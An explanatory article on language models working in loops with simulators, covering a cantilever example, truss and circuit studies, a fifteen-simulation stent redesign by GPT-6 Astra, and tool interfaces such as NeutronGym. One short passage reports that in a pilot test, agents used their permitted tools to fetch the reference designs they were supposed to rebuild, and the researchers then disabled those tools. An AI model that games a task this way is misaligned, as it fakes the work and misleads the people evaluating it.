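# Language models in a loop with simulators: how simulation results check and correct proposed designs

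## What a simulation loop is

In a simulation loop, a language model proposes a design, a simulator computes how it would behave, and the model revises the design using the results. The loop repeats until a design meets its specification or the loop reaches its simulation limit. Researchers have built such loops to design trusses and electronic filters and to schedule work in data centres, and some engineers now work in much the same way on ordinary products.

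A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. That text covers a good deal of engineering, so a model such as ChatGPT can suggest a plausible bracket or circuit within seconds. But someone who wants to know how far the bracket bends under a given load has to calculate it. In a simulation loop, a simulator, which is a program built for such calculations, does this.

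### The parts

A *simulator* is a program that uses equations or rules to compute how a described system would behave. Many simulators are based on the physics of solids, fluids or circuits. Others imitate computer systems. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models judge simulator results, gives the example of comparing two ways of routing network traffic without installing either.

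The *solver* is the part of a simulator that computes the numerical solution. The equations for a bending bracket hold at infinitely many points, and for most shapes nobody can solve them exactly. The simulator therefore divides the bracket into small cells, which together form the *mesh*, and the solver computes approximate values for each cell. For structures, the usual technique of this kind is the finite element method. A finer mesh generally brings the answer closer to the exact one but takes longer to compute. The result has reached *numerical convergence* when refining the mesh further no longer changes it by an amount that matters. Engineers also say that a solver that works by repeated approximation has converged when its successive approximations stop changing, but this can happen even on a mesh that is far too coarse.

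Whoever builds a loop also has to decide what the model may change. The *design values* are the numbers or choices that the model may set, such as a thickness or a list of which parts connect to which. Everything else that defines the simulation, such as loads, materials, mesh and solver settings, is the *set-up*. The *objective* is the measured quantity to minimize or maximize, often weight or cost. A *limit* is a condition that a valid design must meet, such as a maximum stress. Simulations can take anything from milliseconds to days, so a method usually also has a *simulation budget*, which is the number of simulations it may use.

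### The five steps

In outline, the whole procedure fits into a dozen lines:

```
history = empty
while simulations remain in the budget:
    design = model proposes, given specification and history   # 1 propose
    if design fails a quick check:                             # 2 check
        add the fault to history
        go back to step 1
    results = simulator runs design with the set-up            # 3 simulate
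    add design and a report of results to history              # 4 report
    if the model chooses to stop:                              # 5 revise or stop
        leave the loop
return the best design in history that meets every limit
```

The language model acts in steps 1 and 5, and ordinary code can do the rest. Step 2 saves money because a few lines of code can catch a negative thickness or a wire that leads nowhere, at almost no cost compared with a simulation. Rejected designs don't count against the budget, so the program also needs a cap on rejected attempts. Otherwise, a model that kept repeating one mistake would keep the loop running forever. In some systems the model also writes the set-up, which can introduce silent errors that let the simulation finish but give believable, wrong results.

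### A steel bar, worked by hand

Suppose a steel bar sticks out horizontally from a wall and carries a load at its free end. Engineers call this a cantilever. The bar is 0.5 m long and 30 mm wide, the load is 200 N (about the weight of 20 kg), and the tip may sink by at most 2 mm. The objective is the lightest bar that meets this limit, and the only design value is the thickness *h*. For a slender bar with a rectangular cross-section, the tip sinks by

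δ = 4FL³ / (E b h³)

where *F* is the load, *L* the length, *b* the width and *E* the stiffness of the material, 200 GPa for steel. This formula can play the part of the simulator.

The model proposes a thickness of 10 mm, which passes the check. In metres and newtons, the top of the fraction is 4 × 200 × 0.5³ = 100 and the bottom is 200 × 10⁹ × 0.03 × 0.01³ = 6,000, so the tip sinks by 0.0167 m. The model receives the report "deflection 16.7 mm, limit 2 mm, fail".

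The model can now use the simulated deflection to calculate a new thickness. Deflection falls with the cube of the thickness, and it has to fall by a factor of 16.7 / 2, or about 8.3. The cube root of 8.3 is about 2.03, so the bar should be about 2.03 times as thick, or 20.3 mm. At that thickness the deflection would be 1.99 mm, barely under the 2 mm limit, so the model proposes 20.5 mm. The second simulation gives a deflection of 1.9 mm, and the design passes. Stopping here is sensible because the thinnest bar that meets the limit would be only about 1% lighter.

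Two simulations were enough because the report contained a measurement and the model could apply a physical law to it. With only a "fail", the model would have had to use trial and error, starting with 12 mm and then perhaps 15 mm. This bar doesn't need a loop, because anyone with the formula can rearrange it to give *h* directly. Loops are useful for the many designs that have no such formula.

### Two questions about a result

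The 20.5 mm bar meets the specification in this simulation, but a real bar on a real wall might still sink by 2 mm or more. Relying on the simulation to predict the real bar's behavior requires *verification*, which checks that the simulator has solved its equations correctly, and *validation*, which checks that they are the right equations for the purpose.

The bar can illustrate a failure of verification. Suppose that, instead of using the exact formula, the simulator cuts the bar into *n* equal pieces along its length and treats the bending within each piece as uniform, equal to its value at the middle of the piece. The computed deflection is then too small by a fraction 1/(4n²). The results for two thicknesses are as follows.

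| Pieces in the mesh | Deflection, 20.5 mm bar | Deflection, 19 mm bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 mm | 1.82 mm |
| 2 | 1.81 mm | 2.28 mm |
| 4 | 1.90 mm | 2.39 mm |
| 8 | 1.93 mm | 2.42 mm |
| Exact formula | 1.93 mm | 2.43 mm |

On the one-piece mesh, the 19 mm bar passes even though it really bends too far. It is also lighter than the 20.5 mm bar, so a loop searching for the lightest bar would choose it over that one, then continue down to about 18.4 mm, where the true deflection is 2.7 mm. Rerunning the 19 mm bar with two pieces reveals the error. Going from four pieces to eight changes the answer by only about 1%, which most engineers would consider converged for a job like this.

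Validation is harder because refinement doesn't help. The formula assumes that the wall holds the bar rigidly. If the mounting tilts by 0.2 degrees under the load, the tip sinks a further 1.7 mm, for a total of about 3.7 mm. A bar that leaves the mill at 20.25 mm instead of 20.5 mm also slightly exceeds the deflection limit. Finding these problems requires knowing the wall and the mill, or hanging 20 kg on a real bar.

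Hwang and colleagues describe validation as judging a simulator's fidelity relative to its intended use, where fidelity means how closely the simulator reproduces the behaviour that matters for the decision. On that view, nobody can certify a simulator for every use. The bending formula may be accurate enough for choosing the thickness of a shelf bracket but useless for predicting when the bracket's weld will crack.

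### Why the measurement comes from outside the model

Two papers from 2024 suggest that asking a model to review its own design may be a poor substitute for running a simulator, though it takes less computation. As Hwang and colleagues summarise them, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction without outside help often fails on reasoning tasks, and Kamoi and colleagues concluded that it helps mainly where reliable external feedback exists. These findings are dated, because the models behind them were far weaker than today's.

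The newer *SIRIS* study had thirteen recent models choose among four designs for software that runs language models for many users at once. Their evidence came from a simulator with a deliberately added flaw that changed the best choice in half of the problems. Each model worked through 58 problems three times, making 174 choices, then reviewed each choice with no new evidence and without being told whether it was right. In the review, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong ones, raising its accuracy by 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and got 15 newly wrong, a gain of about one point.

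A second look can now be worthwhile, at least for some models, but it introduces errors as well as fixing them. It is unclear how much of the gain came from reflection, because the review also let the models open files that they had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code in only 4% of first turns but in 80% of whole conversations, so some of its corrections may have come more from new evidence than from reflection.

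Some quantities cannot be found by reviewing a design. A current model can do the arithmetic for a cantilever unaided, but finding the drag on a new car body takes an enormous calculation, and a model that has neither run that calculation nor seen its output can only estimate the drag.

### From ChatGPT and Modelica to product teams

Engineers were coupling simulators to search algorithms long before language models existed. In 2023, Maxwell, de Kleer and colleagues made an early attempt to bring in a language model, described in *Preliminary Experiments using LLMs for Design*. They used Modelica, a language that describes a physical system as a set of connected components and comes with a simulator. They gave ChatGPT a list of components and asked it to connect them into designs such as a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones.

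ChatGPT decided only how the parts connected. The researchers did not trust it with numbers, and they had some reason not to, since the capacitor in its filter was ten times too large for the task. A conventional optimiser chose the component values by running the simulation repeatedly until the output matched that of a known filter. If no values worked, ChatGPT produced another circuit. The researchers called this "generate and test".

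One of their results shows that such a search can meet its specification with an impractical design. The behaviour of this filter depends on the product of resistance and capacitance, and the optimiser got the product right with a resistor of about 0.01 ohms and a capacitor of about 0.01 farads. The output voltage matched the specification, which covered only voltages. But a one-volt signal at 1 kHz would have to drive about 55 amperes through that circuit, which hardly any real signal source could do.

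Maxwell and colleagues also tried telling ChatGPT what was wrong with a faulty design. Because its answers varied between attempts, they ran each repair ten times with this information and ten times without it. The information helped with a few repairs but made no difference to most, so ChatGPT was in effect producing new circuits for the rest of the system to sort through. ChatGPT did even worse on vehicle drivetrains. Most of its designs had faults that simple repairs to the connections could not fix. One had no brake, which the researchers discovered only when they compared the vehicle's response to the pedal with the correct response.

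Jadhav and Barati Farimani (2024), in *Large Language Model Agent as a Mechanical Designer*, gave the model both halves of the job. Their subject was the flat truss, a framework of straight bars joined at their ends. The supports and the load were fixed. The model could add joints wherever it liked, choose which joints to connect, and give each bar one of eleven cross-sections. A finite element program then computed the stress in every bar. In one of the two tasks, the design had to satisfy

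|σₑ| ≤ σ_max for every bar *e*, and M_total ≤ M_max

where σₑ is the stress in bar *e* and M_total the mass of the truss. Once a design met both limits, the objective was to make the largest stress in any bar as small as possible.

The next prompt instructed the model to repair the truss if it broke a limit, or to improve on it if it was valid. Each prompt also included a ranked list of earlier designs with their scores, to show what had worked. The model decided when further improvement was no longer worth the effort. This loop contained the five steps in nearly complete form and came about a year after the Modelica experiments.

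In the second task, the objective, again to be minimised, was the largest stress divided by the weight of the truss. This is an odd objective on its own, because thicker bars improve the score by both lowering the stress and raising the weight. The mass limit therefore has to stop the truss from growing without end. In an April 2025 revision, Jadhav and Barati Farimani ran the tasks with two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ten times at each of three settings for the randomness of the model's output. The smaller model was slightly better at meeting the limits and took fewer rounds. A third, even smaller model produced designs too poor to evaluate.

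By late 2026 companies were describing similar work on real products. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published in November, presents the company's models as tools for designing, simulating and building physical products, and reports that they already help its own teams test ideas and iterate faster. IT之家's *OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (2026), a Chinese news report, says OpenAI is also working with aerodynamics and crash-safety engineers at Mazda, who use airflow and structural simulation to explore new car designs. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), adds that OpenAI's hardware teams use the models to set up simulations and review designs. It also describes a small test device that two employees designed with GPT-6 Astra in under a week. The device needed several rounds of review and changes before it was fit for production, because the model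 had not always allowed for tolerances, assembly details or the manufacturer's capabilities.

NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* (2026), a blog post from the same month, describes how Jens Jebens, a product manager at the company, investigated whether a robot could take apart a car suspension. Jebens had GPT-6 Astra model the suspension in a drawing program and configure it in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. He then used simulation feedback to revise the robot's tools, including a wrench that had to reach the suspension's bolts. Jebens directed the process throughout, so this was a looser arrangement than the truss loop. He reported that the robot removed a suspension component in simulation.

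## One loop from start to finish: redesigning a stent in fifteen simulations

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (November 2026), Starostina, Hermann and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run the full loop on a magnesium stent, which is much harder to simulate than a truss. Astra was limited to fifteen simulations, the first of which tested the original design. Its best design lowered the strain in the stent's bends by about a third.

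### Why a stent strains in its bends

A stent is a small tube of metal lattice that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A machine squeezes (crimps) it onto a folded balloon at the tip of a catheter. A doctor threads the catheter to the narrowing and inflates the balloon, which stretches the stent against the vessel wall. When the balloon deflates, the stent springs back a little (recoils), but it must stay wide enough to keep the vessel open.

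The stent starts as a tube 16 mm across and 39 mm long, with a wall 0.6 mm thick. Crimping narrows it to about 10 mm, and the balloon expands it to about 23 mm. Its lattice has five zigzag rings joined by eight short links. Each ring has twelve bends, called crowns, with straight legs between them, for a total of 60 crowns.

A ring grows wider mainly because its crowns open, and opening a crown means bending the metal there. If a strut of width *w* turns through an angle *θ* (in radians) spread evenly over a length *s*, the strain at its edges is roughly

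ε = wθ / 2s

Spreading the same turn over twice the length therefore halves the strain. In *Structural Optimization and Fatigue Performance Evaluation of Balloon-Expandable Aortic Valve Stents*, Cai, Zhao and Fang (2026) found this effect when they simulated crimping a heart-valve stent. Permanent deformation began at the curved corners and mostly stayed there. Peak strain was 0.205 in a corner with a long U-shaped arc and 0.267 in a tighter C-shaped one, although the peak stresses differed by less than 4%.

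Magnesium stents dissolve in the body, but their alloys are much less ductile than those of permanent stents, so strain matters more in them than in most stents. The original design also narrows from 0.963 mm in the struts to 0.785 mm at the tip of each crown. Resistance to permanent bending grows roughly with the square of the width, so the tip starts to bend permanently at about two thirds of the load that the full strut could take. Most of the bending then happens in a short stretch at the tip.

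### The objective and the limits

The objective, which Starostina and colleagues call *Q*, is the 90th percentile of the strains of the 60 crowns after recoil, so only six crowns have a higher strain. Strain here means permanent deformation, and a crown's strain is the average over its five most strained mesh cells. The original design has a *Q* of 0.1604, or about 16%.

Using the single highest strain would have been simpler but less reliable. The simulation has to hold the stent at three points to stop it from drifting, and these supports put extra load on the crowns beside them. When the researchers held the original design at a different ring, its highest crown strain fell by 10%, while *Q* fell by only 1.4%.

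The researchers fixed the limits before the first call to the model, along with some rules against scoring loopholes.

| Quantity | Original design | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lumen (inner diameter after recoil) | 21.259 mm | at least 21.249 mm |
| Shortening during expansion | 1.3305 mm | at most 1.3605 mm |
| Metal volume | 229.19 mm³ | at most 229.19 mm³ |
| Length as cut | 38.74 mm | at most 41 mm |

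The task would be much easier without the lumen limit. With longer legs, each crown turns less, but the stent is also springier, so it recoils further and leaves the vessel narrower.

The shortening limit was hard to apply because the measurement is noisy. It depends on the outermost points of the mesh, and building the same design twice can change it by far more than the 0.03 mm tolerance. So when the researchers compared methods, they counted a design as exceeding the limit only if it shortened by more than 1.5305 mm. They gave Astra only the tighter limit of 1.3605 mm.

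### A simulation that skips crimping

The most complete simulation available for this stent, built by Dirk Steglich and Jacques Besson, follows it through crimping, release, expansion and recoil. It took 17 hours to run on the original design. The loop used a reduced version that skips crimping, expands the stent with a rigid cylinder instead of a balloon, and runs in about two hours on one processor core.

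Some evidence supports replacing the balloon with a cylinder. In *Experimentally validated simulation of coronary stents considering different dogboning ratios*, Wiesent, Schultheiß and colleagues (2019) simulated expanding the same steel stent with a folded balloon and with a cylinder. The cylinder gave nearly the same final shape and stresses in under 3 processor-hours instead of about 18. It did not reproduce how a real balloon opens the ends of a stent before the middle, which matters for the vessel wall but probably less for the final strain.

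But their cylinder started from a stent that had already been crimped, so the result doesn't support leaving crimping out. Wiesent and colleagues warn that crimping leaves severe stresses in the metal and strongly affects recoil. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *In vivo and in vitro evaluation of a biodegradable magnesium vascular stent*, similarly criticise earlier work on magnesium stents for ignoring crimping, which can mislead designers about how the stent will behave in the body.

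### One turn of the cycle

In their first message, the researchers gave Astra the geometry, the set-up, the limits and the original design's results for every crown, but no hints about what to change. The work then followed the five steps of the basic loop, except that Astra could submit up to three designs before seeing any of their results.

**Propose.** Astra writes a design file, a short text file that lists whatever differs from the shared defaults. Shared settings include the strut width and the leg length. Each crown can also have its own width, its own tip narrowing and its own position along the stent, plus up to six smooth bumps on its edges. A bump has four settings: which edge it sits on, its centre, its reach and its height. It moves the edge by

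a(1 − t²)³

where *a* is the height and *t* runs from −1 to 1 across the bump, so the edge returns smoothly to its old line on both sides. A negative height removes metal. That comes to 27 values for each crown and 1,620 for all of them, and the links and shared settings bring the total to about 1,650. Astra could not change the number of rings or crowns, or which crowns carry links.

Astra checks designs with a free tool that turns the file into a solid CAD model, measures its volume and applies construction rules, such as a minimum crown width of 0.57 mm. Astra was allowed 60 checks and used 14.

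**Simulate.** Ordinary code divides the solid into a mesh of about 37,000 cells and passes it to Abaqus, a commercial finite element program. Astra never operates Abaqus itself.

**Report.** The digest gives *Q*, how the design compares with each limit, and tables of strain by crown, link and ring. The tables use the same names as the design file, so if the crown on ring 2 at 210 degrees has the worst strain, Astra can find it in the file and change it. Astra can also open the full results, which give values for every cell at every stage, and analyse them with its own Python code. Over the run it wrote 16 programs and looked at one plot.

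**Revise.** The language model must give reasons for each new design and predict its *Q*, lumen, shortening, highest crown strain and three most strained crowns. The next digest lists these predictions beside the results.

### The first round

Starostina and colleagues ran this loop on the stent twice. The first time, they were still building it over a series of pilot sessions. The second time, in what they call the clean run, they used the finished loop and gave Astra nothing from the pilot sessions. The clean run started from a *Q* of 0.160, and its first round tested three different ideas.

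| Design | *Q* predicted | *Q* simulated | Limit broken, as Astra saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer legs, slightly thinner struts | 0.146 | 0.136 | lumen |
| Less tip narrowing, shorter legs | 0.148 | 0.167 | shortening |
| Metal moved along the edges of every crown, narrower link attachments | 0.141 | 0.121 | shortening |

Astra predicted that the long-legged design would miss the lumen limit but submitted it anyway, to measure how much longer legs would reduce strain and diameter. This was a reasonable use of one of the fourteen available simulations, and a program that submits only its best guess would not have run it.

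The design with less tip narrowing performed worse. Wider tips should have helped, since a design with uniform struts and no narrowing had lowered *Q* by 7.5% in the pilot sessions. The shorter legs may have outweighed the benefit of the wider tips, but Astra changed both at once, so the result can't separate their effects.

For the third design, Astra used the original's cell-by-cell strains to decide where metal was needed. It thickened the outer edge at the tip of every crown without a link and removed metal from the shoulders on either side. On the linked crowns it thickened the inner edge instead. *Q* fell by 24%, three quarters of the improvement in the whole run. But this figure depends on the looser reading of the shortening limit. Under the stricter limit that Astra was working to, no design in the first round was valid.

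### From the first idea to the best design

The long-legged design shortened by only 1.15 mm, well inside the limit, but recoiled too far. The reshaped design shortened too much, by 1.44 mm, but had more diameter than it needed. Over the next rounds Astra kept the reshaped crowns and lengthened the legs, by 13% and then by 21%. *Q* kept falling, by at most 0.006 at a time.

The last two rounds each tested one design, adjusting individual crowns and moving no edge by more than 0.04 mm. The thirteenth design was the best, with a *Q* of 0.1085, 32% below the original. It shortens by 1.20 mm, which is valid under any reading of that limit, and its lumen is 0.003 mm above the minimum. Astra's closing summary matches the bending formula: "The largest improvement came from spreading crown bending, not simply thinning struts."

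From the tenth design on, Astra set about 1,200 of the 1,650 values, usually by drawing two or three crown shapes and having a short program copy each shape to a whole family of crowns. If each shape were written out only once, most designs would take 27 to 40 values. The large parametrisation let Astra choose this structure itself and drop it near the end, when single crowns needed attention.

The run took 30 calls to the model and cost $19.44. Astra's output cost $1.81, and the rest was spent on rereading the conversation, which grew with every digest. The fifteen simulations used about 31 processor-hours. The run lasted 35 hours, mainly because the simulations had to queue for software licences that the group shares with colleagues.

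### How large a difference counts

Every design gets a new CAD solid and a new mesh, so even two nearly identical stents score slightly differently. To measure this rebuild noise, the researchers took four designs, thinned their struts by a negligible 0.001 mm, and built, meshed and solved each one again. The scores changed by 0.0008 to 0.0031.

They estimated from these changes that a single score scatters by about 0.0015. The difference between two scores scatters by √2 times as much, or 0.0021, and they took roughly twice that, 0.004, as the smallest difference to treat as real. Astra's total gain of 0.052 is 13 times this threshold. The changes in the last two rounds fall below it, so the scores don't reliably rank the final few designs.

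All four rebuilds scored worse than their originals. This is expected, because the researchers had picked designs that were the best of their series, and the best of several noisy scores is usually slightly lucky. Astra's winning design went from 0.1085 to 0.1088 when they rebuilt it, and it still met every limit. But its lumen margin of 0.003 mm is smaller than the typical scatter of 0.005 mm, so another rebuild could fall just outside the limit. That would make the design formally invalid, even though a few thousandths of a millimetre would make no difference to a patient.

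### Astra's predictions

In the first round, Astra's predictions of *Q* were off by 0.010 to 0.020. From the fourth round on, they were off by at most 0.0035, which is within the rebuild noise. The error in its lumen predictions fell from between 0.03 and 0.045 mm to at most 0.005 mm. That accuracy allowed Astra to finish so close to the lumen limit without crossing it. The error in its shortening predictions fell from around 0.1 mm to about the level of the rebuild noise.

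The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the designs were also changing less. When no edge moves by more than 0.04 mm, predicting that *Q* will stay about the same is already a good forecast. Twelve of the fourteen predictions of *Q* were too low, and the two exceptions both came in the first round, so all of Astra's later predictions were too optimistic. To test more directly whether Astra was using the measured strains, the researchers also shuffled them between crowns.

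### Against an industrial optimiser

Most classical optimisers can't even start on this problem with only fifteen simulations. A simplex search, for instance, needs one simulation per value plus one before it can take a step, which here means more than 1,600. Industrial shape optimisers avoid this by working directly on the mesh. Starostina and colleagues compared Astra with Tosca, a commercial program that does this. After each simulation, Tosca slightly moved about 17,600 points on the stent's surface. It had the same fifteen simulations as Astra and ran from two starting designs.

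Starting from the original stent, Tosca lowered *Q* by 10%, to 0.1444, by its third simulation. *Q* then drifted back up and stayed between 0.146 and 0.155. Tosca was minimising the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, not *Q*, and that stress kept falling until it was 39% below its starting value. But strain built up in small patches around the links and supports that Tosca could not move, reaching 0.47 in the most strained cell. The material data end at a strain of about 0.18, and beyond that the simulation holds the stress constant, so the metal could keep stretching without any rise in stress for Tosca to respond to.

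The other starting design was the one with uniform struts and no tip narrowing, which Astra had proposed in a single call during the pilot sessions. Starting from this design, Tosca lowered *Q* by a further 14% within four simulations and held that level to the end. On a fresh mesh the reduction was 12%.

| Best valid design, change from the original | *Q* | Most strained crown | Most strained cell |
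|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, clean run | −32% | −32% | −32% |
| Tosca, from the original | −10% | −3% | +5% |
| Tosca, from Astra's early design | −20% | −21% | −17% |

The researchers explain the gap by noting that Tosca refines a surface only within the proportions it is given, whereas the original stent needed different proportions, such as longer legs. That stent was also already at its volume limit and very close to its limit on shortening. After Astra changed the proportions, Tosca could improve the design by refining the surface.

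The researchers took Tosca's settings from its installed examples and did not tune them after seeing results. Two other Tosca set-ups, with targets closer to *Q*, failed to beat the original design. The researchers caution that the stent suits Astra, which had direct access to the objective and every limit, while Tosca worked from stand-ins and was given only the volume limit. They think an expert with a better set-up might well succeed, and the results were closer on one of Tosca's own example problems. They had also developed Astra's loop on this stent over several sessions, whereas Tosca was used largely as installed. The comparison is good evidence that Astra did something an untuned shape optimiser doesn't do, but weak evidence about the best such an optimiser could manage.

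### A check on the full deployment

The loop's simulation left out crimping, so a design could look good in it and still fail in use. To check for this, Steglich ran the original and one of Astra's designs through the full simulation, which includes crimping and tracks damage to the metal. Astra had no access to this simulation. The design he tested came from the pilot sessions and had a *Q* about 25% below the original's. The researchers did not run the final best design through the full simulation.

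After crimping and expansion, the 90th percentile of the crown strains was 14% lower than in the original, so the improvement shrank by almost half. The two simulations also used different magnesium alloys, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to crimping.

The simulation measures damage as porosity, the share of the metal taken up by tiny voids. At 0.3%, the voids begin to merge and the metal starts to fail. The worst spot in the original design reached 0.3% when the stent had opened to 15.2 mm, while the worst spot in Astra's design reached it at 16.1 mm. At full expansion, porosity at the worst spot was 3.4% in the original and 1.2% in Astra's design, a reduction of 63%.

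Astra's design was worse in other ways. By full expansion, 8.6% of its metal had passed the 0.3% mark, compared with 7.0% in the original. Spreading the bending had reduced the damage at the worst spots by distributing it over more of the metal, and *Q* did not penalise this because it depends only on the most strained cells of each crown. Astra's design also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and at full crimp the tips of facing crowns touched. The loop could not have caught either of these two problems, because its simulation skips crimping.

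It's unclear how the final design would do in the same test, since it changes the stent in different ways from the pilot design. The pilot design thinned the struts from 0.96 to 0.78 mm, while the final one leaves their width almost unchanged, trims the shoulders and has legs a fifth longer. Using the full simulation inside the loop would have taken 16 to 29 times as much computing per run as the reduced one, but a single full run on the final design would have shown how it performs.

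Astra's stent has so far existed only in simulation, and even the full simulation can't replace tests on a real stent. Chen and colleagues did such tests on an earlier magnesium design. Their classical optimiser needed 72 iterations on a flat model of a single repeated strut, with crimping included. They then cut the stent from magnesium tube and measured a radial strength 9% higher than that of the starting design. Finally, they implanted coated versions in twelve rabbits and saw no clots or early renarrowing.

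### What people supplied

Astra was the only language model that worked on the stent. It did two runs, one of which was used to develop the loop. Starostina and colleagues say they don't know how much the result would vary from run to run. The original stent also comes from an openly published research design, and a current commercial stent would probably leave less room for improvement.

People wrote the set-up, the digest, the objective and the parametrisation. They deliberately did not let Astra write the set-up, because a weaker model had written simulations that ran but measured the wrong thing. The parametrisation took the most work, and every new part needs its own.

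Astra had some influence on the parametrisation. At the end of a session, it listed design changes that the parametrisation did not allow. After one pilot session, the list included smoother reinforcement of the shoulders and non-circular inner edges, and the researchers added the edge bumps in response. The best design from the first round of the clean run used those bumps. The clean run therefore started without any messages or designs from the pilot sessions, but with a parametrisation that those sessions had shaped.

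At the end of the clean run, the first item on Astra's list was separate control of the leg and crown widths. Tosca had already changed the two widths separately when it started from Astra's early design. It thinned every leg by about a quarter of a millimetre and moved the metal to the crowns, which Astra's parametrisation did not allow.

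## From proposal to completed run: parameters, tools and error repair

Astra redesigned the stent by editing a design file, while ordinary code built the mesh and ran Abaqus. In other loops, the model writes the simulator's entire input, assembles a design through tool calls, or chooses how finely the solver works. The interface determines which mistakes the model can make, and recovering from those mistakes takes a good deal of engineering.

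### Five ways to act on a simulator

| What the model does | What it can express | Errors the interface rules out | Who controls the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the raw input file | Anything the simulator accepts | None | The model |
| Writes code that generates the input | The same, with loops and calculations | None | The model |
| Fills in a fixed schema | Whatever the schema has a field for | Missing fields, values of the wrong kind | The schema's author, except for fields left to the model |
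| Calls typed tools | Whatever the tools can do, in any order | Unknown names, malformed calls | The tools' author and the model together |
| Adjusts solver settings | Accuracy and running time, but not the design | Changes to anything else | The model, for those settings only |

A model that writes raw input files has the most freedom but the least protection against errors. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) worked with GEOS, which simulates fluid flow and rock deformation underground. Its input format has about 275 kinds of element and nearly 3,000 attributes, and it changes between releases, so a model can easily write outdated syntax. OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source package for fluid flow, needs a directory of text files that must agree with one another. One heat-transfer problem that the researchers tried needs 56 of these files. Even with a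 complete working example in its prompt, the model wrote only about 43, and none of five attempts ran. When ordinary code supplied the missing files from templates, five out of five attempts ran.

A model that writes a program to generate the input has the same freedom, and it can also use loops and calculations. A few lines of code can place a hundred identical pillars at equal spacing. But the program can also fail, because of a wrong file path or a call to a function that doesn't exist.

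A schema is a form with named fields that each accept only certain kinds of value. The stent's design file was a schema, and *VFEAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a model fills in a strict schema for structural problems before an Abaqus run. Whoever writes the schema also decides which designs are possible, which is why Astra could not set the stent's leg and crown widths separately.

Typed tools are functions that the model calls by name, with inputs of a declared kind, such as a number or the name of an existing object. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 26 such tools for experiments in MuJoCo, a simulator of rigid bodies. The tools push and move objects, advance time, read off positions and energies, and submit an answer. At least 99.9% of every model's calls were valid, but a valid call can still be a useless experiment, and the models answered only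 29% to 50% of the mechanics problems correctly, averaged over different limits on the number of turns.

The tools can also be too limited for the task. In one problem, the model had to find a friction coefficient from the angle at which a block starts to slide down a ramp. DeepSeek R1 calculated an angle from the block's coordinates and answered after two of its five turns. Chan and colleagues count this as answering too early, which seems fair, but none of the 26 tools sets an object's angle directly, so the proper experiment would have been awkward to run.

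Some loops let the model control only a simulation's numerical settings, such as the mesh density or the time step. This may be a poor use of a language model. Taverniers and colleagues cite *SimulCost*, a comparison across eleven simulators in which a language model could take longer to tune the settings than a conventional scan through the values. Solver settings can also change a simulation's results. The researchers raised the first time step of a GEOS run a thousandfold and switched off a safeguard on the solver's corrections. The run finished and passed its physics checks, but its results differed from the original run's by up to 8.6%, above the acceptable 1%.

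### One tool call in NeutronGym

*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) presents a tool interface for designing neutron instruments, which direct a beam of neutrons at a sample to study its structure. The simulator, McStas, traces many random neutron paths through an instrument. Its input is a text file that lists the components in the order the beam meets them: a source, the optics, the sample and the monitors that record the beam.

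NeutronGym gives the model 22 tools, so it doesn't have to write this file. The model calls them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to other programs. A program that offers tools runs as an MCP server. The software that runs the model requests a list of the server's tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes, and passes the list to the model. When the model writes a call, the software sends it to the server and adds the reply to the conversation. Because the format is standard, one server can work with many different models.

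Suppose the model is adding a neutron source. It first requests the source's description and receives a table of parameters with their types, units and default values. It then calls the tool that adds a component, giving a position and some parameter values, but it writes `focus_wx` instead of `focus_xw`, the McStas parameter for the width of the area at which the source aims. The server checks each name against the component's metadata, rejects the call because `focus_wx` is not listed, and suggests the nearest valid name. The model corrects the name and calls the tool again. Without this check, the mistake would have appeared only later, as a compiler error from a file with perhaps dozens of components.

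Once the instrument is complete, another tool checks it for missing parameters and structural faults without running a simulation. The model then starts a simulation and requests the results. For each monitor, it receives the beam's intensity with an error estimate, the number of neutrons counted, and the position and width of the peak. The results tool never returns the raw arrays, but the model can request a plot or a slice of the data.

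These checks work on names and structure. If the model places the source at 5 m instead of 0.5 m, the call goes through.

Tools can also give agents too much access. McStas ships with many published instruments as examples, and in a pilot test the agents used permitted tools to fetch the reference design in four of seven attempts. Ding and Do therefore disabled the three tools that could open examples or outside files before testing any models.

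### Rebuilding published instruments

The McStasBench test has 16 scored tasks based mainly on 12 published instruments. In 12 tasks the model must rebuild an instrument from a specification sheet, in three it must do the same for slightly altered versions, and in one it must improve an instrument. The sheets list every component with its position and parameters, so rebuilding is closer to careful transcription than to design. An instrument passes only if every graded measurement, such as beam intensity or width, matches the reference within a tolerance. Of the 39 passes, 32 matched the reference exactly.

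Seven models tried each task twice, once with the tools and up to 50 turns, and once without tools, writing the whole file in a single completion.

| Model | Passes with tools (of 16) | Passes in one completion (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 0 |
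| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0 |
| All seven | 19 of 112 | 20 of 112 |

The totals are almost equal, and the differences for single models are too small to mean much. The largest relative gap, Qwen3-32B's three passes against none, would occur by chance in more than one comparison in five even if the tools made no difference. Seven passes out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 67%.

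The tools changed the failures much more than the passes, replacing many syntax errors with unfinished work. With tools, 57 of the 93 failures were attempts that never produced a finished instrument. With a single completion, 53 of the 92 failures were files that did not compile, and another 32, all from the two Qwen models, were not recognisable as instrument files.

Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception. Nine of its eleven failures with tools were instruments that did not compile, although the server checks every component and parameter name. Published instruments set many of their parameters with C expressions and variables, and the name check probably misses mistakes in them.

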